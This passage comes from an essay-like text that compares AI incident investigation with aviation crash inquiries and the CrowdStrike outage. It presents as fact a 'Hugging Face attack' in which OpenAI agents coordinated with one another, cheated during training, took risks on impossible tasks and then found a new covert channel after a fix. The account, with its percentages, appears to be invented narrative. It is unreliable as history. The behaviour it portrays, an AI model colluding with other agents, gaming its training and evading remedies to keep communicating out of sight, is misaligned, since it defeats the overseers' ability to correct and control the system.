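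They think this worked because the engineers understood their machines. They write that when an AI misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

In its investigation, OpenAI found that before July none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the attack. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI concluded that agents took greater risks when they were stuck on apparently impossible problems, and it is now training models to stop or ask for help instead. Other developers can use both the finding and the remedy.

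Investigators of AI incidents also have an advantage over aircraft crash investigators, who can't repeat a crash to test whether a new alarm would have prevented it. AI investigators often have a record of everything an agent did and much of the text it generated while working, and they can easily run a new safeguard on that record to see whether it would have caught the problem.

The attack may also have made cooperation easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomes the joint letter as a major landmark because it put AI companies and some of their strongest critics partly on the same side. Yudkowsky and Soares also see some use in shocks. They note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the moment to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. People with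 a plan for AI could likewise use a limited disaster to carry it out.

Stated fairly, then, the optimistic case is that AI companies will have many failures small enough to survive, investigators can learn from them, and governments will require everyone to apply the lessons. Aviation has official investigators and regulators who can ground an aircraft, while AI developers still investigate themselves or invite outsiders on agreed terms. Even in aviation, people don't always learn in time. The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, and the second came less than five months later.

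### How much the CrowdStrike outage can teach

CrowdStrike is an easy case for learning, because anyone who knew how the sensor worked could see why a length check solved the problem.

The causes of the Hugging Face attack are less certain. OpenAI can show which tasks the agents were stuck on and how their cheating increased during training, but it says only that the training "may have contributed" to what they did later. OpenAI's summary doesn't explain why some agents found the same messages as the others but refused to take part. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether new training has removed the tendency or only made it rarer in situations that resemble the old ones.

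Unlike Channel File 291, the faulty file behind the CrowdStrike outage, the agents could also adapt to a fix. Within days of OpenAI rebuilding the service they had been misusing, they found another way to communicate through it.

Some precautions work even when nobody understands the cause of a failure. A staged rollout would have contained the CrowdStrike outage even if engineers had never found the missing length check. Releasing an AI system gradually can also help, but only if the system behaves in the early stages as it will later. If it causes harm only after weeks of work, or only when it is given an impossible task, the release could be complete before the harm appears.
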